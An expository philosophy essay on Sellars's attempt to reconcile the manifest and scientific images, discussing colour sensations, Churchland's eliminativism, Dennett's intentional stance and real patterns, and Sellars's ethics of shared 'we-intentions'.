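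Rosenthal keeps sense impressions but gives a different account of their nature. He holds that a sensation is one of pink because of its place among other sensations, closer to red than to green, for instance. Brain states could stand in those relations without being pink or homogeneous. Sellars rejected this because he thought the pink of the sensation had to be the same pink that people first found in the cube, not just something with a corresponding place in an ordering. This requirement commits him to a new physics. Unless there is a better argument for it than the boundary argument, Rosenthal's account seems preferable because it needs no new physics.

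### What someone who knew all the physics would know about pink

Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who learns everything about light, surfaces, eyes and nerves in a black-and-white room, without ever having had a sensation of colour. He held that she would learn a new fact on first seeing red. Thomas Nagel argued that no objective description could capture what such an experience is like, and Ned Block has said that words can at best point readers towards something they must experience for themselves.

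Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, replies that colour sensations seem indescribable only if we try to describe them one at a time. An experimenter can start with one coloured light or surface and change it until a person can just tell the difference. By repeating this in every direction until the person no longer sees anything, the experimenter builds a map in which each colour has its own place. The procedure does not depend on people's reports about their inner lives, and it works with animals that can be trained to respond to differences. If the map has no symmetry, two people whose sensations were swapped would differ in which colours they could tell apart, so the swap would be detectable. Rosenthal concludes that a colour sensation can be described even to somebody who has never had it.

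The learner could work out such a map from its knowledge of human nerves, or take it from experiments. (Researchers have looked for a similar arrangement in the colour concepts of AI models.) The learner would then know that pink is nearer to red than to green, that a white wall looks pink in pink light, and which two shades a given person will confuse, but it would lack the sensation. Jackson and Rosenthal disagree about whether it would also lack a fact. Rosenthal's map does not fully settle this, since he takes for granted that things appear to people and leaves room for a separate theory of why they do.

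Given Sellars's distinction, "all the physics" could mean two things. A learner with a complete physics2 would have no basic term for pink and no way to define one. A learner with the enlarged physics Sellars hoped for would have such a term, though it might still never have seen anything pink. Either learner could predict which ice cubes people would call pink.

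## Thoughts and purposes in a physical world

Sellars thought that fitting the color pink into the scientific image might take a new physics, but he expected thoughts to be much easier. People conceive of a sensation by its quality but of a thought by its functional role, meaning what it does within a system rather than what it is made of. So nothing in the idea of a thought rules out its being a process in the brain.

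### Thoughts on the model of speech

In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Sellars notes that Descartes expected the brain to contain states corresponding to sensations, but never seriously considered that it might also contain states corresponding to thoughts. Descartes would have argued that people know what thinking is without knowing anything about the brain. Sellars answers that people also knew what tables were before they had heard of particles, yet Descartes identified tables with systems of particles.

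A more serious objection starts from colour, which philosophers had moved from tables into the mind. If thoughts are brain processes, philosophers must also find a place for the qualities thoughts seem to have in introspection. Moving these qualities into the introspection itself, which Sellars compares to robbing Peter to pay Paul, doesn't solve the problem, because introspection is also thinking.

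Sellars replies that thoughts do not appear to us as having qualities. A novelist shows what a character is thinking by quoting the thought, as if the character had spoken. Someone who is aware of thinking that it is cold outside knows directly, without inferring it from their own behaviour, that something is going on in them which the sentence "It is cold outside" would properly express. But they don't learn from this awareness what that something consists of.

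In the first of Sellars's two comparisons, someone thinks of the cause of a disease as "germs", which are like a colony of rabbits in that they multiply geometrically. Unlike rabbits, they are imperceptible, cause symptoms once there are enough of them in the body, and spread from person to person. When microscopists later find bacilli that behave in this way, anyone can identify them with the germs. It doesn't matter that bacilli have no fur, because fur was never part of the analogy.

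In the second, someone follows a chess game in a foreign country by telegraph. The report begins with two pawn moves, P-K3 for White and P-QB3 for Black. The follower knows that chess pieces come in many shapes and that the board might be vertical or even distorted, as long as its squares stay connected in the right way. The pieces abroad must have some shape and size, but the follower thinks of them only as whatever makes possible a sequence of changes with the same structure as a game at home. Castling is then a change with a certain place in that structure. Similarly, the thought that it is cold outside is whatever relates to a person's other thoughts and circumstances roughly as the sentence "It is cold outside" relates to other sentences and to the occasions for using it. Frost on the window might prompt the thought, and the thought might lead to the thought of a coat.

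Sellars concludes that identifying thoughts with brain processes leaves no "qualitative" remainder to explain, and that this identification is even more straightforward than identifying tables with particles. But he admits that thinking and sensing are closely connected, especially in perception, so if sensations turned out not to be physical, he would have to reconsider thoughts as well.

The chess example also shows that a role can include rules. A player may castle only under certain conditions, and someone who knew only which changes usually follow which could not tell an unusual move from an illegal one. The role of a thought likewise includes what a person ought to conclude from it. Sellars held that persons are more than thinkers, since they also have duties to one another.

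### Churchland's case against beliefs

The example of the germs has a happy ending, because microscopists found something that fitted the description. They might have found nothing of the kind. Paul Churchland, who had studied under Sellars, thought that beliefs and desires could well turn out that way (Sellars's followers later split over how much of the manifest image science should replace). Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues roughly as follows:

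1. When people explain each other's behaviour by beliefs, desires and fears, they are using an empirical theory, which philosophers call folk psychology.
2. An empirical theory can be false, and if it is bad enough, people should stop believing in the things it posits.
3. Folk psychology leaves a great deal unexplained, has hardly improved in over two thousand years, and does not connect with the other sciences.
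4. Neuroscience may therefore replace it, and beliefs would go the way of the spirits that alchemists believed in.

To support the first premise, Churchland points out that everyday explanations rely on rough laws. For example, someone who fears that something is so wants it not to be so. Someone who believes one thing, and believes that a second follows from it, will believe the second unless confused or distracted. He thinks these laws work like the laws of physics, which use relations between numbers to relate masses, forces and accelerations. The everyday laws relate beliefs and desires using relations between propositions, such as one implying another.

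To support the third premise, he lists things that folk psychology barely explains, including sleep, mental illness, memory, and how a fielder catches a ball on the run. Its account of learning is especially weak because it treats learning as storing and manipulating beliefs, yet infants have to learn how to do that. People once applied folk psychology more widely but now apply it only to humans and the higher animals, and even there, he says, they explain behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. Meanwhile physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are growing into a single account of human beings that has no place for beliefs.

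Some of these complaints are stronger than others. The shrinking territory is the history Sellars told about the wind, which he called refinement, and a theory doesn't get worse when people stop applying it to the weather. It is also not obvious that a theory of why people act should explain sleep. The lack of connection with neuroscience is more worrying, although we would not expect concepts of functional roles to match a list of kinds of nerve cell.

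Some critics reject the first premise. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, call the argument valid but deny that folk psychology is an empirical theory. Churchland answers three other replies.

Functionalists say that beliefs are abstract states defined by their roles, so no discovery about brain tissue could show that there are none. Churchland replies that alchemy could have been defended in the same way. Alchemists said that metals shine and melt because of a spirit called mercury. A defender could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being disposed to shine, melt and combine in certain ways, whatever the stuff is made of. This would have protected alchemy from refutation by chemistry without making it a better theory. The reply works against anyone who uses Sellars's chess game to prove that there are thoughts, because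 the game shows only that a brain process could be a thought. But the comparison is weaker on prediction. Churchland himself says that alchemists owed what control they had mostly to craft skills rather than to their theory, whereas he calls people's success in predicting each other remarkable.

A second reply is that folk psychology describes how people ought to think, so their failure to think that way does not refute it. Churchland answers that its laws, like the gas law, describe what happens, not what ought to happen, and that people just happen to value most of the patterns described. They do not value, for example, the pattern that a person who wants something with all their heart, and learns that it will not happen, is usually shattered. Churchland's answer seems too quick. When a gas departs from the gas law, physicists conclude that the law is only approximate. But someone who knows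 that the shop shuts on Sundays and that today is Sunday, and still expects to find it open, has made a mistake. Churchland expects neuroscience to yield better standards of thinking, but neuroscientists would already need some standard to call the new ones better.

The third reply is that Churchland refutes himself, because the sentence "there are no beliefs" means nothing unless it expresses a belief. He answers that this assumes a theory of meaning based on folk psychology. He offers a parallel, which he credits to Patricia Churchland, in which a seventeenth-century believer in vital spirit argues that anyone who denies vital spirit must lack it, and so must be dead and unable to say anything. The parallel defeats the simple version of the objection, but Churchland still has to explain how someone can assert something without believing it.

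He also describes how people might live without the concept of belief. In one story, neuroscientists describe brain states as "solids" in a four- or five-dimensional space, and a spoken sentence is only a one-dimensional projection of such a solid, like a shadow on a wall. In another, people link their brains by implants and give up speech. He calculates that the nerves joining the two halves of a brain can carry more than 200 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. He means these stories to show that replacing folk psychology is conceivable, but they do not make it likely.

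### Dennett's intentional stance

Churchland assumes that if there are beliefs, neuroscientists should find something in the brain that matches them. Daniel Dennett looks for beliefs in what people do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, a person works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, a person assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium.

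A person who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. By default, they assume that it believes the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests, and that it has basic desires, such as for survival, food and comfort. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation.

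Dennett holds that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance. This seems to count too many things as believers. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that treating the lectern this way gives people no new predictions. A thermostat is harder to dismiss, and he is willing to grant it a few very minimal beliefs. Little about it makes its states concern heat, since the same device could equally control the water in a tank. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it could do fewer other jobs with each addition, until in practice only one interpretation of its states would fit. Dennett thinks a person differs from a thermostat only in degree, though the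 difference is very large.

If having a belief depends on how well a stance works, beliefs might seem to exist only for observers who need the stance. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians so intelligent that humans are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing prices, without needing to think of anyone as wanting or believing anything.

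Dennett argues that these Martians would still be missing something. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, and someone else could have placed it for him, with much the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, they have missed a real pattern in the world.

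Dennett then imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after they watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate, among a vast number of other things, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. Without the idea of an intention, the Martian would find the human's success miraculous.

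### How a noisy pattern can be real

To say that the Martians miss a real pattern, Dennett needs a test for which patterns are real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes one from the mathematics of compression. A set of data contains a pattern if some exact description of it is shorter than an item-by-item list.

Suppose a printer makes a row of 64 dots by printing four black dots and then four white ones, eight times over, and a fault then reverses the colour of two dots. A sender needs 64 bits to report the row dot by dot. The sender can instead give the repeating block of eight dots (8 bits), the number of exceptions (4 bits, enough for up to 15) and the position of each exception (6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64). Either message also needs one bit to show which method the sender used.

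| Reversed dots | Block plus exceptions | Dot by dot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 bits | 65 bits |
| 2 | 25 bits | 65 bits |
| 8 | 61 bits | 65 bits |
| 9 | 67 bits | 65 bits |

With two reversed dots, the rule "four black, four white" is false of the row, but it still saves 40 bits, and the receiver can reconstruct every dot. With nine reversed dots, this method no longer saves space. A better method would, because there are about 27.5 billion ways to choose nine dots from 64, and 35 bits are enough to specify one of them, which brings the message down to 48 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Naming the row "Alf" doesn't provide a shorter description, because a general system would need a name for every possible row, and the names would then be as long as the rows.

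*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) gives the general formula for the total description length of data D using a model M. It is L(M) + L(D|M), the length of the model plus the length of whatever the model gets wrong. In the example, the first term covers the block and the second covers the exceptions. For a person, the model consists of beliefs, desires and an assumption of rationality, and the exceptions are lapses such as forgetting the wine.

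Dennett can use this to answer Churchland. He accepts that neuroscientists could in principle predict much of what folk psychology treats as noise. But the more detail they include, the closer they come to listing the data item by item, and the harder their predictions are to work out. For example, anyone can predict that a person will duck a thrown brick, but not by tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals from nerve to nerve. Dennett even likes Churchland's image of sentences as projections of something more complicated in the brain, but he thinks beliefs are real enough if we can predict so well by talking about them. He contrasts them with the elaborate patterns astrologers describe, which nobody has got rich by betting on.

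A drawback of this view is that two patterns can be equally real. Suppose that Jones and Brown both predict what Ella will do, using different accounts of what she believes and wants. Each is usually right and attributes the failures to noise, but they fail on different occasions. Dennett thinks that there may be no further fact about which account gives her real beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of the idea, likewise assumes that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. James W. McAllister, a philosopher of science, has raised a related worry that data in general contain so many patterns that it is hard to say which are evidence of anything. Jones and Brown will usually agree about Ella, because people's behaviour is rich enough to rule out most alternatives, but they may still disagree about what she wants on an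 occasion when it matters a great deal.

### Whether the Martians need the pattern

Dennett thinks the Martians must at least have the concept of an agent. They observe, theorise and communicate, so they must see themselves and each other as having beliefs and aims, even if they don't see human beings that way. A Martian who makes a bet with a human being is already treating that person as more than a cloud of particles. This argument works for sociable Martians but is less convincing for a solitary machine that only computes where particles will go, since such a machine might make predictions without seeing itself as a predictor.

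Martians with unlimited computing power would not need the pattern just to make predictions. They could work out what would have happened if the stockbroker had used his other hand, or sent a colleague, by running the physics again for each case. They would have an endless list of cases with the same outcome and lack only a statement of what the cases have in common. Without that statement they would understand less, but their predictions would be just as accurate.

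Finding the pattern might also take the Martians a lot of computation. Checking a suggested rule, such as "four black, four white", takes one pass along the row, but thinking of the rule can be much harder. Gładziejewski points out that no program can compute the length of the shortest description for every string. The form of the data also affects how easy a pattern is to find. Dennett remarks that if someone rewrote one of his noisy pictures of black and white bars as a string of hexadecimal digits, hardly anyone would notice the pattern. The Martians' best chance would be to start with the concept of an agent that they already apply to themselves and try it on human beings.

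A learner with limited computing power is in a different position, which Dennett illustrates with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. One simple rule fixes everything that happens, yet some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their form as they cross the grid, and others destroy gliders that run into them. A large enough arrangement could play chess. An observer who recognised it as a chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of computing trillions of cells through many thousands of steps.

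*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the role of computing power precise by defining "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that an observer with a given amount of computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. In its account of the Game of Life, an observer with unlimited computing power can run the rule, while a weaker one has to learn the kinds of object, how fast they move, and what happens when they collide, and so ends up with a richer set of concepts.

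Needing a pattern doesn't guarantee finding one. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. Under one rule, the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, and there was little structure to learn. Under another, they made no progress. Under a third, they improved slowly as they used more computing power, and learned a good deal of structure. In a separate chess experiment, models learned more structure when they were given the final position and had to predict the moves than when they were given the moves first. The difference disappeared when the models had very little computing power, probably because they learned only surface regularities.

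These experiments suggest that a learner is most likely to find beliefs and desires if its computing power is limited, but not too limited. With too little, it would pick up only superficial habits, and with no limit, it could rely on physics. Every actual learner is nowhere near able to predict a dinner party from particles, so if it has to predict what individual people will do, it has a strong reason to find the pattern Dennett describes, or something close to it. The physics alone gives it no such reason. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks insects one by one, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. A learner that forecasts traffic or electricity demand might likewise treat people in aggregate, and never need the idea of a person who wants something.

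A learner using the intentional stance would have to know what a reasonable person ought to conclude from the evidence, because the stance's predictions depend on that. But it could make those predictions without respecting what anyone wanted, as a swindler does.

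## Values as shared intentions

Sellars thought that regarding people as persons takes more than predicting what they will believe and want. A swindler may predict this as well as his victims' friends can. For Sellars, regarding people as persons also includes having an intention about how "we" are to behave towards one another, and he located values in intentions of this kind. Loeffler, in *The Metaphysics of Practice*, a review of the 2023 edition of Sellars's writings on ethics and action, notes that Sellars regarded his ethics as the key to reconciling the two images.

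### Why no description adds up to a person

In the last pages of *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Sellars asks whether scientists could define the concept of a person in their own terms, as they can in principle define the concepts of biochemistry in terms of subatomic physics. One familiar objection is that people could often have acted differently, whereas physical systems develop according to laws. Sellars thinks a defender of the reduction could answer this by treating "she could have done otherwise" as an extraordinarily complex defined expression, distinct from a chemist's remark about how salt would have behaved.

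He still holds that the reduction is impossible, and that the impossibility is logical, so no discovery could remove it. He doesn't argue for this in the lectures but says that his remarks contain the essential clues. They suggest the following argument:

1. To recognise someone as a person is, in part, to think of them and oneself as members of one community.
2. A community's standards of right and wrong are its members' most general common intentions about how members are to behave. Thinking of someone as a fellow member therefore includes thinking "we shall do A in circumstances C".
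3. Someone who thinks this is rehearsing an intention, not classifying or explaining anything.
4. A definition in scientific terms, however long, only classifies or explains.
5. Therefore no such definition can replace the concept of a person.

Promises show the same gap. A complete physical account of a woman saying "I promise to pay you on Friday" would include her brain, her voice and what she does on Friday. Someone who read this account aloud would not be promising anything.

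Critics will probably attack the first premise. The swindler seems to know that his victims are persons, though he does not intend to treat them decently. Sellars could answer that the swindler knows only whom other people count as persons, much as an atheist can know which objects a congregation holds sacred. This reply saves the argument, but it brings recognising a person close to respecting one, so it is less surprising that no description amounts to respect.

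If the reduction fails, Sellars seems to have three choices: say that persons have minds that science leaves out, deny that there are persons, or go back to treating particles as a device for calculation. He rejects all three because he thinks the part of the concept of a person that resists reduction was never a rival description. It therefore only needs to be "joined to" the scientific image, not reconciled with it, much as a walker can mark a route on a map without correcting the map.

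The account of values as shared intentions covers only part of what people say about each other. In Sellars's example, a speaker says that a man wanted to do one thing, thought it his duty to do another, and was forced to do a third. Sellars grants that the speaker is describing the man as well as doing "something more". The man's thoughts and sensations therefore still need a place in the scientific image, and for sensations Sellars could only hope that a new physics would provide one.

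### Explaining moral agents without moral claims

Sellars also held that norms are "causally reducible" to natural facts, though not logically reducible to them. Klemick, in *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism*, quotes Sellars's explanation that one can give a causal account of the history of moral agents "without making ethical assertions". If a sailor finds a purse and returns it, a scientist might explain this by the sailor's upbringing, her nervous system and her thought that she ought to give the purse back. The scientist has to mention this thought but need not agree with it.

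Jeremy Randel Koons rejects the thesis of causal reducibility in *Situating Sellars's Ethical Theory in the Contemporary Landscape* (Koons, 2019), the introduction to his book on Sellars's ethics. He says that Sellars's own argument for scientific realism works against the thesis. Sellars believes in molecules because they improve our explanations. If norms improve our explanations too, Sellars should presumably accept that scientists cannot do without them. Koons concludes that norms are both logically and causally irreducible. He thinks the resulting naturalism is more complicated but does not need abstract objects.

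Koons takes Sellars's thesis to be only that two expressions can differ in meaning and still apply to the same things, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" roughly do. Read this way, the thesis gives nobody reason to expect a future science to replace talk of norms with pure description. In *The Ethics of Wilfrid Sellars*, a review of Koons's book, Sachs finds this argument cogent but is not convinced. He thinks it makes the matter too easy, because causal reduction belongs to the philosophy of science and not to the theory of meaning. He adds that Sellars himself was unclear about this distinction.

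The dispute depends on whether a norm ever explains something that people's acceptance of it does not. If two clerks add up the same column and get the same total, we would naturally say they agree because the total is correct. A scientist could say instead that both learned the same procedure. But the scientist may need the idea of adding correctly to describe what they learned as addition, rather than as addition plus each clerk's usual mistakes. If so, Koons is right, and Sellars was wrong to think that a finished science could explain everything people do without using norms. Sellars's account of values might still survive, because it is about what people express when they say "ought".

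### Reasoning with "shall"

Sellars developed this account in response to two theories that he thought were each half right. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer said that moral judgements express feelings, which explains why they move people to act. But Ayer accepted that, on this view, "thrift is a virtue" and "thrift is a vice" do not contradict each other. Intuitionists treated moral judgements as real judgements with logical relations, but had trouble explaining why making one should move anyone to act. Sellars chose intentions because people both act on them and reason with them.

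Sellars uses "shall" only to express an intention and "will" only for a plain statement about the future. Someone with almost no food in the cupboard may predict that she will eat a light dinner without intending to eat one. An intention to do something here and now is a volition, and it normally leads straight to action. Sellars thinks that a child who says "Now I shall raise my hand" but has no tendency to raise it doesn't yet understand "shall". People can also intend that something shall be the case, which roughly means intending to do whatever is necessary to bring it about.

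Sellars treats "shall" as an operator on a description of what the person intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two rules for it:

- **Implication:** Shall(A) implies Shall(B) if and only if A implies B.
- **So-be-it:** Shall be [φ], together with the fact p, implies Shall be [φ and p].

The first rule reflects Sellars's view that an ideally rational being would intend whatever its intentions imply, just as it would believe whatever its beliefs imply. Causal laws can support these implications, because he regards a law of nature as a licence to infer one thing from another.

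The second rule is needed because Sellars allows words such as "not" and "and" only inside the brackets. "Shall [I will not smoke]" expresses an intention to refrain from smoking. "Not Shall [I will smoke]" would have to express the lack of an intention, and Sellars thinks a person can report such a lack but cannot express it. The same restriction rules out "and" between an intention and a fact, so the fact has to go inside the brackets. The reasoner must also separate what is up to her (φ) from what is not (p). Otherwise she could treat her own laziness as a fact and plan around it.

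Suppose the staff of a clinic share the intention that every dose of insulin they give shall be reliable. Insulin is a protein, and freezing can make its molecules clump together, so insulin that has frozen is no longer reliable. One morning a nurse sees from the fridge thermometer that the temperature fell well below zero overnight.

| The nurse's thought | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Shall-we [every dose is reliable] | The intention the staff share |
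| Shall-we [no dose comes from insulin that has frozen] | Implication, using the chemistry |
| Shall-we [no dose comes from insulin that has frozen, and the insulin in this fridge froze] | So-be-it, using the thermometer |
| Shall-we [no dose comes from this fridge] | Implication |
| Shall-we [no dose comes from this fridge, and one will unless I empty it] | So-be-it, using what she knows about the ward |
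| Shall [I empty the fridge now] | Implication, given that she shares the intention |

She then empties the fridge. She knows from the chemistry what the staff's intention requires, but she does not get the intention from the chemistry. A poisoner who knew the same facts would leave the fridge alone. Sellars imagined people eventually describing all their actions and circumstances in scientific terms. The nurse might then think of the whole ward as a physicist would, but she would still need the "shall" to relate the physicist's world to her purposes. Sellars admitted that for now people can do this only in imagination.

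The example works because emptying the fridge is the only way to stop someone using the insulin. In practice, the nurse could label it or warn her colleagues. Koons objects that Sellars bases practical reasoning on what is causally necessary for an end, although people can usually reach an end in more than one way. He replaces the strict implications with "material" inferences, which depend on subject matter rather than logical form, such as "Fido is a dog, so Fido is a mammal." In practical reasoning, these inferences can have exceptions, so the nurse may conclude that she should empty the fridge, then change her mind when she learns that the manufacturer wants to test the insulin. Koons also adopts Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to partial plans, which people fill in as they go. Sachs agrees with this repair, and it changes little in Sellars's view, since he explained inference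 this way outside ethics.

### From "we shall" to "we ought"

Reasoning of this kind can be logically valid and still be wicked. Suppose that Harry wants his inheritance now, and that if he wants it now, he ought to kill his father. Nobody concludes that Harry ought to kill his father. Sellars explains that the "if" sentence is only logical advice. It means that one intention implies another, and Harry could respond by giving up the first. A moral "ought" has to start from an intention that is reasonable in itself.

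Sellars considers impartial benevolence, the intention that everyone should fare well. He thinks it is worthy and close to morality, but benevolent people have similar but separate intentions, not a single shared one. If one person intends to order vanilla ice cream and another intends to order chocolate, they aren't disagreeing, and the same is true of private intentions about more serious things. Moral judgements can contradict each other, so Sellars needs intentions that people can share in a stricter sense.

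Sellars called shared intentions "we-intentions". In his example, two members of a Whooping Crane Preservation Society each say "we shall do whatever it takes to save the whooping crane". They express the same intention, and a disillusioned member who says "we shall not" contradicts them both. A we-intention can also differ from what the same person would intend privately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a citizen who intends, as a citizen, that the winners of an election take office, though the prospect horrifies him.

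It is hard to say what makes an intention a we-intention. Koons draws on later theories of joint commitment, in which members of a group commit themselves together and can hold each other to it. Grand Valley State University's *Abstracts* (2021), from a conference on Sellars, include an opposing proposal, that others need only be able to share the intention. This proposal fits Sellars's statement that someone can have an intention of this form even if nobody else shares it. But if only one person has the we-intention, it binds nobody else unless there is a reason why others should share it.

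Sellars's supreme moral principle is the we-intention that our welfare shall be maximised. He argues that this intention is reasonable in itself, as the crane example helps to show. The Society would not exist if its members did not intend to save the crane, so anyone thinking as a member must share that intention. Similarly, he says, people form a moral community by thinking of each other as "one of us" and willing the common good from that point of view. More specific duties follow from the supreme principle and the facts. Causing pain nearly always reduces welfare, so we shall not cause pain except in unusual cases. For Sellars, this amounts to saying that causing pain is generally wrong.

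This moves rather quickly from the idea of a common good to maximising that good. People could form a community by resolving to keep their promises and leave each other in peace, without trying to maximise anything. OUPblog likewise notes that Sellars leaves open who "we" are and what is good for us.

Some critics doubt that "ought" could mean "we shall". Klemick discusses Paul Hurley's objection that a person who says "I ought" endorses the intention as reasonable, while someone who says "I shall" only expresses it. Hurley thinks Sellars introduced his account in terms of "shall" when he believed that intentions could be reasonable only relative to other intentions, and went beyond that account once he accepted that some are reasonable in themselves. Klemick replies that the argument about membership accounts for this endorsement, because anyone who speaks as a member is already committed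 to the founding intention and whatever follows from it.

Stovall, in *Understanding What We Ought and Shall Do*, raises a simpler difficulty. People say "we ought to, and we shall not", as the prophets did when they saw how their communities were behaving. If "ought" just means "we shall", they were contradicting themselves. Permission is also a problem. Someone might think that she ought to go to a lecture, that she may sit at the front or the back, and that she shall sit at the front. Her intention to sit at the front does not express the thought that she may also sit at the back. Koons agrees that Sellars's logic, as it stands, cannot express permission.

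Stovall's solution is to keep two sets of plans, one for what people ought to do and another for what they intend. In the first set, a person chooses an action "single-mindedly" if she rejects every alternative to it, and "indifferently" if she could have chosen some alternative without changing any of her single-minded choices. For example, she goes to the lecture single-mindedly but picks her seat indifferently. The prophets' complaint now makes sense, because the plan for what the community ought to do can differ from the plan it intends to carry out. But Stovall has to give up Sellars's simplest claim, that "ought" is a special case of "shall". He also reopens a question Sellars hoped to have answered, which is why someone who judges that she ought to do something should intend to do it.

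### Who belongs to "we"

The argument about membership has an obvious limit. People who never joined the Society have no duty to do whatever it takes to save the crane. If morality is to apply to everyone, the moral community has to be one that nobody can simply decline to join. In *Science and Metaphysics* (1968), Sellars says that this would follow from two premises:

1. Anyone who regards themselves as rational thereby accepts, at least implicitly, that they must meet standards of knowledge that apply to every rational being.
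2. The shared intention to promote success in gaining knowledge implies the shared intention to promote welfare in general.

Sellars thought the first premise was plausible but had no argument for the second, and he called this line of reasoning "incomplete". If both premises were true, every rational being would implicitly think of itself as a member of one ethical community. Since Sellars thought that a community exists when its members think of themselves as members, this community would exist even if hardly anyone had noticed it.

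Klemick traces the idea to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who argued that reasoning from samples succeeds only in the long run, and that no individual lives long enough to rely on that. Anyone who reasons this way must therefore identify with the whole community of inquirers and put its interests first. The argument is ingenious, but those interests are in finding things out. Mathematicians in two countries at war can read each other's journals and accept the same standards of proof while each side hopes the other will starve.

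A defender might reply that hungry or frightened people do poor mathematics, so anyone who intends knowledge to grow must intend people to be fed and safe. Sellars's implication rule would then extend the shared intention to whatever welfare inquiry needs, but no further. People who contribute nothing to knowledge would have no claim to welfare, and the rule would not forbid enslaving a librarian as long as the librarian stayed productive.

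Sellars had earlier given a different argument, in several papers of the 1960s, that nobody can live a full life without loving other people for their own sake. An intelligent concern for oneself therefore supports love of one's neighbour, which in turn supports the moral point of view. Klemick points out that Sellars did not use this argument in the 1968 book and seems never to have returned to it. In 1980 Sellars still called "Why should I be moral?" a perfectly meaningful question, but he did not answer it.

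One of the 2021 conference papers offers an argument on Sellars's behalf. Any dispute between rule-followers can in principle end with one giving the other a good reason. Giving reasons is itself subject to rules, so all rule-followers share some rules, and in that minimal sense they are a community. The members of any community must intend each other's good as members, so all rule-followers must intend each other's good. But the argument uses "community" in two senses. Enemy armies that both follow the laws of war are a community in the minimal sense, yet they don't have to promote each other's well-being.

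Koons thinks Sellars was too pessimistic. He argues mainly against the rational egoist, who holds that each person has reason to promote only their own welfare. Koons argues that nobody can become a rational agent alone, because the norms a person learns to follow already involve shared attitudes. Much of a person's welfare and identity also depends on a community. He concludes that it makes no sense to say that one's own welfare matters but the community's does not. He also thinks it is a mistake to demand an entirely non-moral justification for morality, since no other kind of knowledge meets such a standard.

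These are good points against the egoist, who has to explain why only one part of something so interconnected should matter. They are less effective against someone with narrow loyalties. A villager who owes her language, her standards and her happiness to her village has reason to care about it, but the village may owe nothing to people across the sea. Koons needs the community that makes someone an agent to be the community of all rational beings, but his account of upbringing seems to support only a much smaller one.

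### Rival groups, outsiders and dissenters

The same gap leaves Sellars open to relativism. If one group says "we shall bury our dead" and another says "we shall burn ours", they mean different people by "we", so they don't contradict each other. That seems harmless for funerals. But suppose slaveholders intend to promote "our" welfare and exclude their slaves from "us". An abolitionist who tells them they are wrong surely means to contradict them.

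Koons replies that a single universal principle permits different customs where circumstances differ, since what promotes welfare when food is scarce may not promote it when food is plentiful. Sachs doesn't try to decide whether this refutes the relativist. Koons's reply accounts for groups that pursue everyone's welfare by different means, but the slaveholders and the abolitionist disagree about whose welfare counts.

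The 1962 essay suggests a better reply. Sellars says that a person belongs to many communities, some nested inside others, and that the widest is everyone with whom that person can have meaningful discourse. Slaveholders give their slaves orders, ask them questions and believe their reports. By this test, slaveholders already belong to the same community as the people they exclude, and the two groups must share at least the standards that make conversation possible. Whether they must also share an intention to promote each other's welfare depends on the premise for which Sellars had no argument.

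People who share no relevant intention raise a different problem. Suppose a confidence trickster understands what everyone else means by "ought" and doesn't care. Sellars can explain how the rest of us can still say that he ought to stop, because we are expressing an intention about how anyone in the moral community should behave, and we count him as a member. The British philosopher Bernard Williams would have asked whether the trickster himself has a reason to stop, since he thought a person's reasons must connect with something that already moves them. A speaker at the 2021 conference answers for Sellars that most of a person's reasons come from their roles in a society, not from private desires. A trickster who depends on other people to keep their word may well have such a role. But he could also use the role only to deceive people, and it is not clear that Sellars can show that the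 trickster has made a mistake in reasoning.

Disagreement within a group is easier to handle if the members share an aim. Two members of the Society who disagree about whether to buy a marsh or breed cranes in captivity can study cranes to help settle the question. Klemick explains that, in Sellars's view, members of the moral community would agree in their shared intentions if they knew all the relevant facts about what promotes welfare. Such facts help less if people disagree about what welfare is, or about whether it matters more than honour. In an earlier essay, Sellars said that people who use moral language take on the task of reaching agreement, and that those who stop believing their moral disagreements can be resolved have given up the moral framework. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that agreement is possible.

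Reformers show why Sellars was right that one person can have a we-intention alone. Someone who opposes slavery when everybody else accepts it is expressing an intention as one of "us", even though the others do not yet share it. She isn't misreporting what the group intends, and her case rests on what their common welfare requires.

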